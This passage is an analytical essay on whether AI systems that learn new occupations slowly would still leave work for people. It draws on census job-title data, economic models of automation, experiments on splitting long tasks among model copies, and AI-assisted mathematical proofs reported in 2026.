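The complaint is reasonable if the question is whether one system is as intelligent as one person. It would be strange to deny that a surgeon has general intelligence just because she could not also become a composer. But the 2023 commenter was asking what work would be left for people, and for that question the system should be compared with a whole workforce. A person can fill one job, or perhaps two, while a developer can run a million copies of a model and assign them to every occupation at once.

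Those copies do not each need to know everything. One could learn nursing and another tax law, as people do, provided that the original system could learn either. The whole-species standard is demanding because the copies share this starting point. People differ in aptitude, so a job that one person cannot learn may suit another, but every copy shares any gap in what the original system can learn.

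### Must a machine learn as fast as a person?

Ericsson's ten-year rule partly reflects the limits of human stamina. His two better groups of violinists practised alone for about three and a half hours a day, in sessions averaging 80 minutes, and napped to recover. A learner that never tired could complete the best group's 7,410 hours of practice in about ten months.

Copies of an AI system can shorten the calendar time further if they pool what they learn, either in shared notes or by having the developer train the next version on all of their experience. A thousand copies working for 20 hours each would accumulate 20,000 hours of experience in less than a day, as much as a person gets in a decade of full-time work. This helps only with learning that can happen in parallel. If the results of a new operation take six months to appear, a thousand copies would have to wait for them as long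 as a surgeon does.

The number of examples needed is a separate comparison, and in a new occupation it may matter more than speed. Suppose the occupation handles 500 cases in its first year, divided among ten workers. Each person sees 50 cases, but ten copies that pool their experience can all learn from 500. The machine could need up to ten times as many examples as a person and still keep pace. In general, if *W* workers divide the cases equally, a person needs *h* of them to become competent and a machine needs *m*, the pooled copies keep pace as long as

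m ≤ W × h

People share experience too, by talking to colleagues and writing up cases, so the machine's real advantage is smaller. Clients may also forbid copies from sharing confidential information. If the machine needed a thousand times as many examples as a person, ten copies could not make up the difference, however fast they ran.

Training costs also differ, because every person has to be trained separately, while a machine may need to learn an occupation only once. Suppose training a machine costs *C*, putting each trained copy to work costs *c*, and training one person costs *k*. If *k* is larger than *c*, the machine is cheaper to train when the occupation needs more than C/(k − c) workers. With invented figures of $10 million for the machine, $100,000 for a person and almost nothing for each copy, that is about 100 workers. In a smaller occupation, people might keep the work because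 they are cheaper to train, even if the machine could learn it. That would not count against the machine on the commenter's standard, which concerns ability.

So a machine can eventually take over an occupation without learning the way people do or from as few examples. But if it becomes competent later than people do, people will still be needed in the meantime. If *r* new occupations appear each year and the machine masters each one *d* years after people have, then at any time there will be about r × d occupations that only people can do. With a three-year delay, that is 3 occupations if one appears each year and 300 if a hundred do.

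## How fast does new work appear, and would people keep it?

If a machine masters each new occupation some years after people do, the amount of work left for people depends on how fast new occupations appear. Counting occupations is a poor way to measure this. The American census lists "drama therapist" and "software developer" as one job title each, but far more people develop software. Economists have therefore estimated what share of American workers have new kinds of jobs.

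### New job titles since 1940

People who answer the American census describe their work in their own words, and Census Bureau staff look up each description in an index of about 35,000 occupational titles. When staff keep finding a description that fits none of the titles, managers decide whether the work is distinct and common enough to get its own title. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the index up to 2018 to find the titles the Bureau had added. They matched the lists by computer, then removed by hand any title that only reworded an existing one, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed.

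"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60% of Americans at work in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. The added titles include airplane designer (1950), artificial intelligence specialist (2000), wind turbine technician (2010) and cybersecurity analyst (2018).

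The 60% is an estimate, because the Bureau does not report how many workers hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles within each broader occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, this method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work, even if hardly anyone holds the new titles yet.

*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same economists, avoids this problem by using confidential census surveys from 2011 to 2023 that contain each worker's own job description. The researchers found that 18.3% of workers held job titles introduced since 1970, whereas the older method would have put the share at about a third. The direct count is better evidence, though it may be a little low because they treated doubtful matches as old work. A similar count for 1950 found that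 7.2% of workers held titles introduced since 1930.

Nobody has made a direct count for the years since 1940. The older method may work better over 78 years than over 50, because most of the titles have had time to attract workers. Even so, the true figure could well be lower than 60%.

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including many middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980, new work shifted towards the professions for college graduates and mostly towards low-paid personal and health services for people without a college education. In both 1950 and the recent surveys, people in new work were younger, better educated and more likely to live in cities.

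Some people also seem to move into new work repeatedly. Autor and colleagues followed individual workers and found that 19% of those in new job titles in 1940 were in new titles in 1950, compared with 7.2% of those who started in older ones. A machine competing for new work would therefore be competing with people who take it up more readily than the typical adult.

### What a new title shows

The Bureau added "fingernail technician" to the index in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. People had painted nails and recommended wine long before then, but the jobs had been too rare to list. Other new titles describe an old trade that requires some new knowledge. A solar photovoltaic electrician, a title added in 2018, needs to know about solar panels, but an AI system that could already do an electrician's job would know most of the rest.

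A few titles do mark something entirely new, but a title can enter the index long after the work begins. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant, and in 1910 as inventor of aeroplanes. "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until the 1950 edition. By then aircraft design had textbooks, university courses and four decades of records, so a learner no longer faced the shortage of training data that the 2023 commenter had in mind.

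Autor and colleagues used a language model to sort the job titles introduced since 1970 by whether they were linked to new technology, and checked a sample by hand. A little over half of the titles were, but only about a third of the people in new work, or 6% of all workers, held them. The other new jobs may also require training, as drama therapy does, but the technological ones are the most likely to depend on knowledge that nobody had in 1970.

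An occupation can also come to require new expertise without getting a new title. Surgeons have the same title as in 1940 but perform operations that nobody could perform then. The share of workers in new titles therefore overstates new expertise in some occupations and understates it in others.

Pay gives some idea of how long new expertise stays scarce. Workers in technological titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 earned nearly 10% more than comparable workers in old titles. The premium was about 4% for titles from 1980 to 2000, and close to zero for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think that the premium fades as more people acquire the expertise, although falling demand for ageing skills could be part of the reason. If they are right, employers wait a decade or more for enough people to learn some new work, so a machine that learned it in five years would not be particularly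 late.

### Turnover and delay

The census figures make it possible to work out roughly how much employment a slow-learning machine would leave to people. Suppose that new occupations draw a constant fraction *k* of all workers each year, and that occupations of every age lose workers in proportion. After *t* years, the share of employment still in the original occupations is e^(−kt). If 60% of employment is new after 78 years, 40% is left, so

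e^(−78k) = 0.4, which gives k = 0.0117

or about 1.2% a year. The direct count of 18.3% over roughly 47 years gives a much lower rate of 0.43%, and the 1950 count gives 0.37%.

Now suppose an AI system can do every occupation that is at least *L* years old, but no younger one. The share of employment out of its reach is then

1 − e^(−kL)

The table gives this share for three delays, and the time before half of employment would be in occupations that a frozen model had never learned. The 10% rate is invented, to show what would happen if new work appeared much faster.

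| Yearly turnover | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 20-year delay | Years until half of employment is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% (direct count since 1970) | 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 161 |
| 1.17% (estimate since 1940) | 1% | 6% | 21% | 59 |
| 10% (invented) | 10% | 39% | 86% | 7 |

The share of work that a model can do keeps shrinking if the model never learns, as the commenter feared, but at past rates it shrinks slowly. Even at the higher of the two measured rates, new work would take 59 years to reach half of employment. If shares of employment match shares of economic value, a model that could do all work at the start would fail the stricter reading of OpenAI's charter at that point. Developers replace their models far more often than every 59 years. If a replacement trained on the new work arrived within a year, only about 1% of employment would be in work the old model couldn't do.

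If turnover were 10% a year, the delay would matter a great deal, but people would also have trouble keeping up. About 39% of employment would be in occupations less than five years old, where nobody could have five years' experience. Turnover that fast favours the fastest learners, and people may not be the fastest.

The formula behind these results simplifies by assuming that the machine can already do every old occupation and has to learn every new one. It also assumes that new occupations reach their full size at once. Real ones usually fill up gradually, so the figures for short delays are probably too high.

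The rate of turnover isn't constant either. Autor and colleagues found that fewer new titles appeared in occupations exposed to Chinese import competition. But their follow-up found that in American counties where the government paid for large factories during the Second World War, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher by 1950 than in similar counties. AI could raise the rate by increasing incomes and creating demand, or lower it by taking over the occupations where new work usually starts.

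The most misleading assumption may be that every occupation has the same delay. Suppose the machine learns nine out of ten new occupations immediately but can never learn the tenth. The occupations it cannot learn would eventually make up a tenth of all employment, however quickly it learned the others. The average delay can therefore look short even if people permanently keep one kind of work.

Over the next few years, though, new occupations are unlikely to absorb many of the people who lose their jobs to AI, so most would have to find work in existing ones. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models 2026 to 2030, with AI automating a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers looking for jobs in other occupations. At the two measured rates, 2% to 5% of employment would be in new occupations after four years.

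### Why economists gave new tasks to people

The calculation does not show why a machine would take up new work later than people do. Economists have usually assumed that it would. The standard account is the model in Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 paper *The Race between Man and Machine*.

Acemoglu and Restrepo imagine all the tasks in the economy in a line, numbered from N − 1 to N, with the newest at the top. Machines can do the tasks up to a threshold *I*, and only people can do the tasks above it. Where both can do a task, employers choose the cheaper. A person's output per hour on task *i* is γ(i), so at wage *W* a unit of the task costs W/γ(i) if a person does it and *R*, the price of renting the machine, if a machine does. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that γ(i) rises along the line, which gives people their greatest advantage in the newest tasks.

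Two kinds of progress then have opposite effects on the share of tasks that people do. Automation raises *I*, so machines take over tasks that people used to do. Innovation raises *N*, which adds a task for people at the top of the line and removes an obsolete one, done by machines, at the bottom. When employers use machines for everything up to *I*, people's share of the tasks is *N* − *I*. If *I* and *N* rise at the same speed, that share stays constant, however long automation continues.

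To add the delay to this model, suppose *N* rises by *g* each year and machines become able to do each task *L* years after it appears. People then keep a share g × L, which is about 6% when *g* is 1.17% and the delay is five years, as in the table. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines cannot do a task when it is new. The 2023 commenter presents the same assumption as a limit of AI and gives a reason for it, which is that a machine has no data to learn a new task from.

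The assumption was reasonable for most of the history of automation, because engineers could not design a machine for a task until people had done it long enough to make it routine. But a system that can follow new instructions, or learn as it goes, might start doing a new task on the day the task appears. If so, *I* would rise with *N*, and innovation would no longer create work for people.

We cannot tell from the census data whether people really have this advantage, because the census counts only people. If machines did a new task from the start, nobody would report it as their occupation and the index would never include it. Autor and colleagues say that automation may well have created new tasks for machines, but that they could not measure them. Their figures show that a great deal of new work has gone to people, but not what proportion of all new work that was or whether the proportion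 will last. In his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (March 2026) still listed as open questions whether AI would lead to new tasks, how many and how quickly.

In one set of simulations, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of national income settles at about 40% if automation brings no new tasks for people and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. The simulations assume that the new tasks go to people, so they show how much that assumption affects labour's share but provide no evidence that it is true.

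### Models in which machines can do everything

Several recent models drop the assumption that people have an advantage in new work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide jobs into very small, unchanging "atomistic" tasks that are close to the basic functions of the brain. In their view, innovation creates new jobs only by recombining these tasks. Their example is prompt engineering. A prompt engineer defines the desired result, writes instructions for an AI system, reads and judges the output, and decides whether to try again. People did all of these kinds of tasks before generative AI existed.

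Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. If there is no upper limit, some work always remains for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, as they think the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse to what a machine earns for the same work. In their simulations, wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in a scenario where full automation takes five. Total income keeps growing, at 18% a year in the long run.

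The lower labour share does not depend on their model. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the field in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that fully automating production reliably raises growth and lowers labour's share of income.

If Korinek and Suh are right that new jobs only recombine old pieces of work, a machine that could do all those pieces would need no new ability for a new occupation, though it might still need new knowledge. When the first chatbots appeared, people already knew how to judge writing, but someone had to find out which instructions worked best on these systems. The ability to find this out is presumably one of the brain functions in Korinek and Suh's model. If so, a machine at the end of their scenario could also learn new occupations, and they would not count the commenter's frozen system as AGI.

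Restrepo, who helped build the 2018 model, has since written one without its central assumption. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) begins with a list of every kind of valuable work. For each kind, α is the amount of computation needed to replace one unit of human work, and it is infinite if no machine can do that work. In the model, each α becomes finite by its own date, and AGI arrives when all of them are finite.

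He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, while *supplementary* work, which might include hospitality or literature, does not. As computing power grows, machines come to do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Since nobody can earn more than the cost of the computation that would replace them, labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power keeps growing faster than the population.

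Restrepo's list of work is finite, so there is a date by which machines can do all of it. If new occupations kept appearing and machines reached each one after a delay, some work would always be out of reach. Restrepo's model rules out that possibility by assumption, so it does not refute the commenter. He also describes AGI as systems able to do all work "currently accomplished by humans", which is a weaker requirement than doing everything on a list of all valuable work, and the frozen model could meet it.

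In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) suggest an even less demanding definition, under which AI would count as AGI once it could do enough kinds of work for the economy to grow without limit, even if it could not do the rest. An AGI by that definition could produce nearly all of the economy's output while the economy still needed people in some occupations that the AGI could not learn.

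### Being needed and being employed

In the commenter's sense, the economy needs people in an occupation if no available machine can do or learn the work at any price. People may have jobs for other reasons. In Restrepo's model, machines can do everything, but people still work because computing power is limited. It makes sense to use that power where it produces most and let people do the rest.

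By his own figures, this effect could be strong. He cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people, so almost everybody would still have a job after AGI arrived. The estimate for computers dates from 2023 and computing capacity has grown since, but people would keep their jobs for a while even if it were a thousand times larger.

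Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could still run the old economy among themselves. Thompson and colleagues are less confident, because Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They also warn that the owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to change how income is shared. Even a well-paid job would not show that the economy needed the person doing it, and Restrepo concludes that "we would not be missed".

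Cost can keep people in work even where the technology is ready. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Thompson and colleagues also expected some kinds of problem to require vastly more computing power. They noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, was 16%, compared with 62% for people. That evidence has dated quickly, as GPT-6 Astra's score on the next test in the series shows.

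Customers may also want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to see struggle and achieve. A robot that ran faster than every sprinter would not replace them. Restrepo doubts that this applies as widely as people think. He suggests that few parents would refuse their sick child much better treatment from an AI just because it lacked the human touch.

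Societies can also reserve work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these positions "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of them can keep wages growing even when machines could do all the work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a related work, has a scenario in which there are always some tasks "that only humans can perform or that we choose not to automate". Which reason applies makes little difference for predicting wages. But if only humans can perform the tasks, AI has not met the commenter's standard, and if people merely choose not to automate them, it may have.

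These reasons are particularly hard to separate in new occupations, because most of them start small, and a small occupation may not repay the cost of training a machine for it. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this cost into a general model of automation and finds that AI's advantage over people in a task depends on the scale of the task. If an occupation stayed human for this reason, its job title would appear in the census just as it would if AI had tried to learn the work and failed.

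## Can learning a profession be split into shorter tasks?

How soon a machine could take up a new occupation depends on how it learns one. Someone who shares Ngo's view could argue that even ten years of surgical training can be split into shorter tasks, so no system has to learn for ten years at a stretch.

Ngo made the claim only about projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where one worker can continue from what another has produced. Learning mostly produces a new ability in the learner, and it is less obvious how one worker could pass that on to another.

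### Factored cognition

Researchers call dividing up thinking in this way *factored cognition*. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an extreme version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a limited time, say an hour, to answer a question, and may put sub-questions to copies of themselves. Each copy gets a fresh hour and may consult further copies. Each person sees only their own question and the answers that come back, which they combine into a reply. Christiano wanted a way to train AI systems that people could trust, not a way to learn professions. Eric Drexler has proposed a looser division of labour among many specialised AI services.

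Such a scheme would have enough labour. If every worker asks ten sub-questions, and this continues for five levels below the first worker, the tree has 111,111 workers. If each works for an hour, their total is more than five times the 20,000 hours in a decade of full-time work. Everyone on a level works at the same time, so the answer could arrive in about six hours. But the answer will be good only if people with an hour and no background can contribute something useful.

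In an experiment reported in 2020, the research organisation Ought asked people to judge short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Together they detected some of the bad arguments, because a false claim often needed an implausible step. But they disagreed a great deal about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected clearer guidelines and larger argument trees to help. The experiment was early and did not involve learning, so it provides little direct evidence about professions, but it does show how much divided work depends on the reliability of each step.

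### Errors in long chains

Suppose a piece of work has *s* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the whole succeeds with probability pˢ. With 1,000 steps and a success rate of 99% per step, that is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004%. Giving each step to a different worker does not change this figure, but it does make each step cheap to repeat. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use this to correct errors. Several workers do the same step independently, and the system accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of any other. In the worst case, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. The system then picks the right one with probability

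pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the chance of an error at each step falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million, and the 1,000-step chain succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Each step takes only a little over three answers on average. A million-step chain would have only a 36% chance of success, but raising *k* to 4 brings that to 99%. The required lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains need not take many more answers per step than short ones.

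Voting helps only if each worker is more likely to be right than wrong. If *p* is 0.4 and k is 3, the right answer wins 23% of the time, which is worse than asking one worker. People entering a new occupation will often be in that position. Copies of one AI model may do even worse, because they have the same gaps in their knowledge. If they all make the same plausible mistake about an unfamiliar job, that mistake will win the vote.

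### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Earlier researchers had found that language models could write the whole solution for up to five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

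In the experiment, each move came from a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap language model from OpenAI. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call. The program accepted a move only once it led by three votes. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), because those often came from muddled reasoning. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers above roughly 700 tokens.

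The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Clustered errors like these could make the method fail, because the arithmetic behind it holds only if errors are independent. Here, voting and discarding suspect answers were enough to prevent a wrong move.

So a system can carry out a very long piece of work even if its parts have no memory of it. But people had long known how to solve this puzzle, and the researchers put the strategy in every prompt. They describe this as a test of carrying out a plan, which they call execution, and leave coming up with the plan, or insight, to future work. The models did usually suggest the same strategy when nobody gave them one, though.

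The puzzle is also unusually easy to hand over. Besides the rules and the strategy, the next worker needs only the position of the disks and the last move. Whoever makes the millionth move needs to know no more about the puzzle than whoever made the first, whereas a surgeon in her tenth year should know more than she did in her first.

### Finding the right split

One reader of Ngo's post objected that, at least in mathematics, "finding the right decomposition is often the hard part". The reader guessed that running an average mathematics undergraduate's reasoning at vastly superhuman speed would probably produce a one-year artificial mathematician but not a fifty-year one.

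In hindsight, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem divides neatly into smaller problems, but it took some of the world's best number theorists to find that division. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. For more than three centuries, nobody knew which smaller problems to solve to prove it. In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey suggested that a counterexample would produce a very strange elliptic curve, a kind of equation that number theorists study for other reasons. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that such a curve would contradict a well-known conjecture. Only then could Andrew Wiles set out to prove the part of the conjecture he needed.

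Meyerson and colleagues themselves ask whether some important tasks can't be split into small enough steps, or whether finding the split would take too much computation. They suggest making the splitting one of the steps, with some agents proposing ways to divide a task in two and others voting on the proposals. Early trials on multiplying large numbers were promising, but multiplication is an easy test because schoolchildren already learn a way to split it up. The researchers also expect voting to be harder for insights than for moves in a puzzle, since two good plans rarely match word for word and some uncertainty may never go away.

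Teachers have already split the learning of established professions into shorter tasks. Medical schools, for example, divide a doctor's training into courses, hospital placements and exams, and generations of doctors have revised this division. A new occupation has no such division to follow. Ready-made divisions are therefore available mainly for professions that also have plenty of training data, where an AI system needs them least.

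A fast machine could try many ways of splitting a profession into shorter tasks and keep the ones that work, but its speed would help only where it did not have to wait years to see whether the training had worked.

### What notes can carry

Even with a good split, each worker has to pass on what they have learned, and Steven Byrnes raised a doubt about this in the thread under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual kind of lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light. By the end he had developed a large set of concepts specific to that device. If someone suggested a less powerful laser, he could immediately list the consequences and start working around the problems, even if the question had never come up before. He argued that the important ability lay in the months of exploring that had made the answer easy, not in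 the second before he answered.

Ngo replied that a month of research on lidar is a one-month task, so his scale already covers it. He thought it unfair to test an AI on the questions that one expert had been studying. This is a fair reply about measurement, but Byrnes's point matters more when the work is split. If thirty workers had each spent a day on the lidar, the last one would have needed Byrnes's concepts as well as a list of his results.

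Suppose learning to tune pianos were split among 120 people, who each work for one month and together are supposed to match a tuner with ten years' experience. Each person has about 167 working hours to read everyone's earlier notes, practise, and write notes for the next person. If each month adds notes that take two hours to read, the 84th person spends 166 hours reading and has about one hour left to practise and write.

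The workers will therefore have to shorten the notes, and will lose something each time. Say that the notes pass on a share *f* of the expertise a worker has at the end of the month, and that each worker adds one month's worth. Expertise after *n* months is then

Eₙ = 1 + f × Eₙ₋₁, with E₁ = 1

and however long the relay continues, it never exceeds 1/(1 − f) months.

| Share the notes pass on | Expertise after 10 years | Most it can ever reach |
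|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 70 months | 100 months |
| 99.9% | 113 months | 1,000 months |

If the notes keep 90% of what was learned at each handover, the relay ends up at the level of someone ten months into the job. The formula is crude because it ignores that a single apprentice also forgets things, and that a worker with good notes may learn more in a month than a beginner would. Still, small losses matter a great deal over 119 handovers.

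Notes also preserve some parts of expertise better than others. A piano tuner's notes can record which customers have damp houses and which makes of piano break strings. They can also explain that two strings slightly out of tune produce a slow beating sound, and how fast the beats should be for each interval. But every new worker has to learn to hear the beats through practice. If this takes a week, three weeks are left for progress. If it takes two months, nobody in the relay ever hears the beats properly or learns the skills that depend on hearing them. Monthly shifts work only if each newcomer, helped by the notes, can relearn within the month whatever the notes leave out.

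An AI system has some advantages here. It reads much faster than a person, although its context is limited. Every copy starts with the same trained abilities, so if one has a good ear, they all do. Its notes can also include programs. A worker who understands the beats could write software that measures them, and the next worker could use it without hearing them. Piano tuners already use electronic devices that do this. In some occupations, such tools might contain much of the expertise, so the last worker would need little of it.

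A model may still be limited in what it can learn from reading. Byrnes argued that no text in the context of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would make it as capable as its much stronger successor, GPT-3. The argument is persuasive for a large difference in general ability, but a strong model entering a new occupation may lack only some facts, methods and habits, which are easier to write down.

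Some AI agents already work through notes. Anthropic has published an annotated record from August 2026 in which an agent running its model Claude kept its visible thinking in files, including one for general notes and one for a theorem's proof, while other Claude agents acted as referees. The task came from an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic reports that Claude did not solve it then but found a new result along the way. The record leaves out the model's private reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the agent's understanding was in the files, and it covers only one project. To find out whether an agent's notes make it better at a job over time, researchers have to measure its performance on that job.

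### The proofs of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several problems that had occupied human experts for decades. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns large systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. It is that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

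Aaronson (2026) says in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Earlier attempts at a proof had failed to overcome the limitations of two known codes, which are ways of representing information with built-in redundancy. OpenAI's model devised a new code that avoids those limitations. Moshkovitz describes it as the older Hadamard code "with a noise test".

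The proof was one result of a broad search. thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried a single model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and released 722 manuscripts, three of which it later withdrew. The solutions took an average of three hours' worth of computing. Henry Yuen, a researcher in quantum computing, had a similar experience to Moshkovitz's in August. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI had solved a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student.

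On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified it the next day. The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

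In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge described what he and Claude each did. He was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the project towards the right counterpart of that setting in the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. Among other things, it worked out how long a crucial chain of transformations had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

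These proofs are strong evidence that a machine can do what people with long careers could not, without needing a career of that length itself. Moshkovitz's seventeen years of work did not mean that anyone had to learn for seventeen years to solve the problem. The proofs also weaken the objection about finding the decomposition. OpenAI's model generally had only a prompt and a problem, so for most of its results it must have found its own way to break the problem down, if it broke it down at all. Byrnes had compared building new fields of mathematics to his work on lidar. A new code is much less than a new field, but it is the kind of original construction he doubted systems like these could produce.

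The Riemann proof is weaker evidence on this point because a person chose the approach. Alpöge already had extensive training, including a doctorate from Princeton. After he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. His six weeks of work with Claude followed at least twelve years of preparation.

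None of this shows that a machine can learn a new occupation, since mathematics is an old one with plenty of textbooks and papers to train on. The proofs show how much a system can do with knowledge that people have written down, but we can't tell from them how it would manage where nobody has written anything.

Mathematics also has an unusually good way of catching mistakes. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, a model may produce thousands of flawed arguments, but Lean rejects any step that does not follow. This is better than voting because it works even when most attempts are wrong. With a reliable check, a worker who is right once in a hundred tries needs about a hundred tries on average to succeed. A vote among such workers would nearly always choose a wrong answer if their mistakes agreed. Few new occupations will come with anything like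 Lean; the first drama therapists, for example, had no program to check whether a session had gone well.

A proof is also a finished task, and producing one need not change the solver. If the weights of OpenAI's model stayed the same, a fresh copy the next day had no information about the new code unless someone supplied the proof. Human mathematicians usually get more than a result from working on a problem. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that struggling with open questions gives them a "taste" for which techniques will work and leads to new conjectures. Yuen spent two years on his problem, which led to some of the work he is proudest of. When a machine produces the answer, that alone does not give people or the machine the same training.

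The proofs have also created new work. OpenAI's write-up is hard for people to read, so Moshkovitz spent several weeks on almost nothing else, studying it with Khot, other colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. In November she gave a three-hour lecture on how the proof works, though she did not reach the last part of the argument. Explaining machine-made proofs to mathematicians was hardly a job a year earlier. She could do it within weeks because she had spent seventeen years on the problem, although GPT-6 Astra was able to help her without that experience.

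## Can broad generalisation take the place of long learning?

Someone who can already do a new job does not need to learn it, however long other people take. The second answer to the 2023 comment is that broad generalisation could let a machine do a new job without learning it, perhaps after a brief look at the job.

### Training for each task or for new ones

In 2020, Richard Ngo distinguished two approaches to building AI. In what he called the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task they want it to do. He compared this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can handle new tasks with little or no training on them because it draws on experience of other tasks. His example was GPT-2, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next word of a text, and which then achieved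 the best results of its time on many other language tasks. Ngo saw the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, since it is fairly arbitrary where one task ends and the next begins.

Ngo thought the task-based approach might automate most of the work even in medicine, law and mathematics, if developers could gather the right data. He was much less hopeful about using it to train an AI chief executive. A CEO's decisions depend on the company's industry, culture and competitors, and on how all of them will change over decades, which is far too much to simulate. There are also very few CEOs to learn from, and the training method often needs billions of steps even for simpler tasks. He expected developers to succeed sooner by training AI on other tasks with plenty of data, until it had general planning and learning skills it could adapt to the job.

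A new occupation is an extreme case of the same problem, because at first nobody has done it. Ngo's argument gives some reason to think a machine could do the work anyway. Neither evolution nor childhood trains people to run companies or write software, but people manage both by reusing more general abilities, such as abstraction and communication.

But people spend years in training even though they generalise so well. Ngo thought that people need little further training to become good CEOs. That is true compared with the length of evolution, but most CEOs have worked for decades before they get the job. Some of those years go on learning things that a language model would already know from its training data, but the rest may be harder to skip.

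### Chollet's measure

A high level of skill does not show how well a system generalises, because its developers may simply have given it enough knowledge or practice. For this reason, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For a single task, it comes down to roughly

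(skill × generalisation) / (priors + experience)

*Skill* is how well the system ends up doing the task. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge it started with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it received while learning. *Generalisation* is how far the task goes beyond what the priors and the training provide.

Suppose two systems become equally good at a new job, with a skill of 1. The first knew 20% of what the job required, got another 20% from experience and had to work out the remaining 60%. Its score is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5. The second knew 70%, got 10% from experience and worked out 20%, so it scores 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.25. (Chollet's three quantities need not add up to 100%, but the example is simpler if they do.) By this measure, the first system is six times as intelligent. An employer might well prefer the second because it needed half as much experience.

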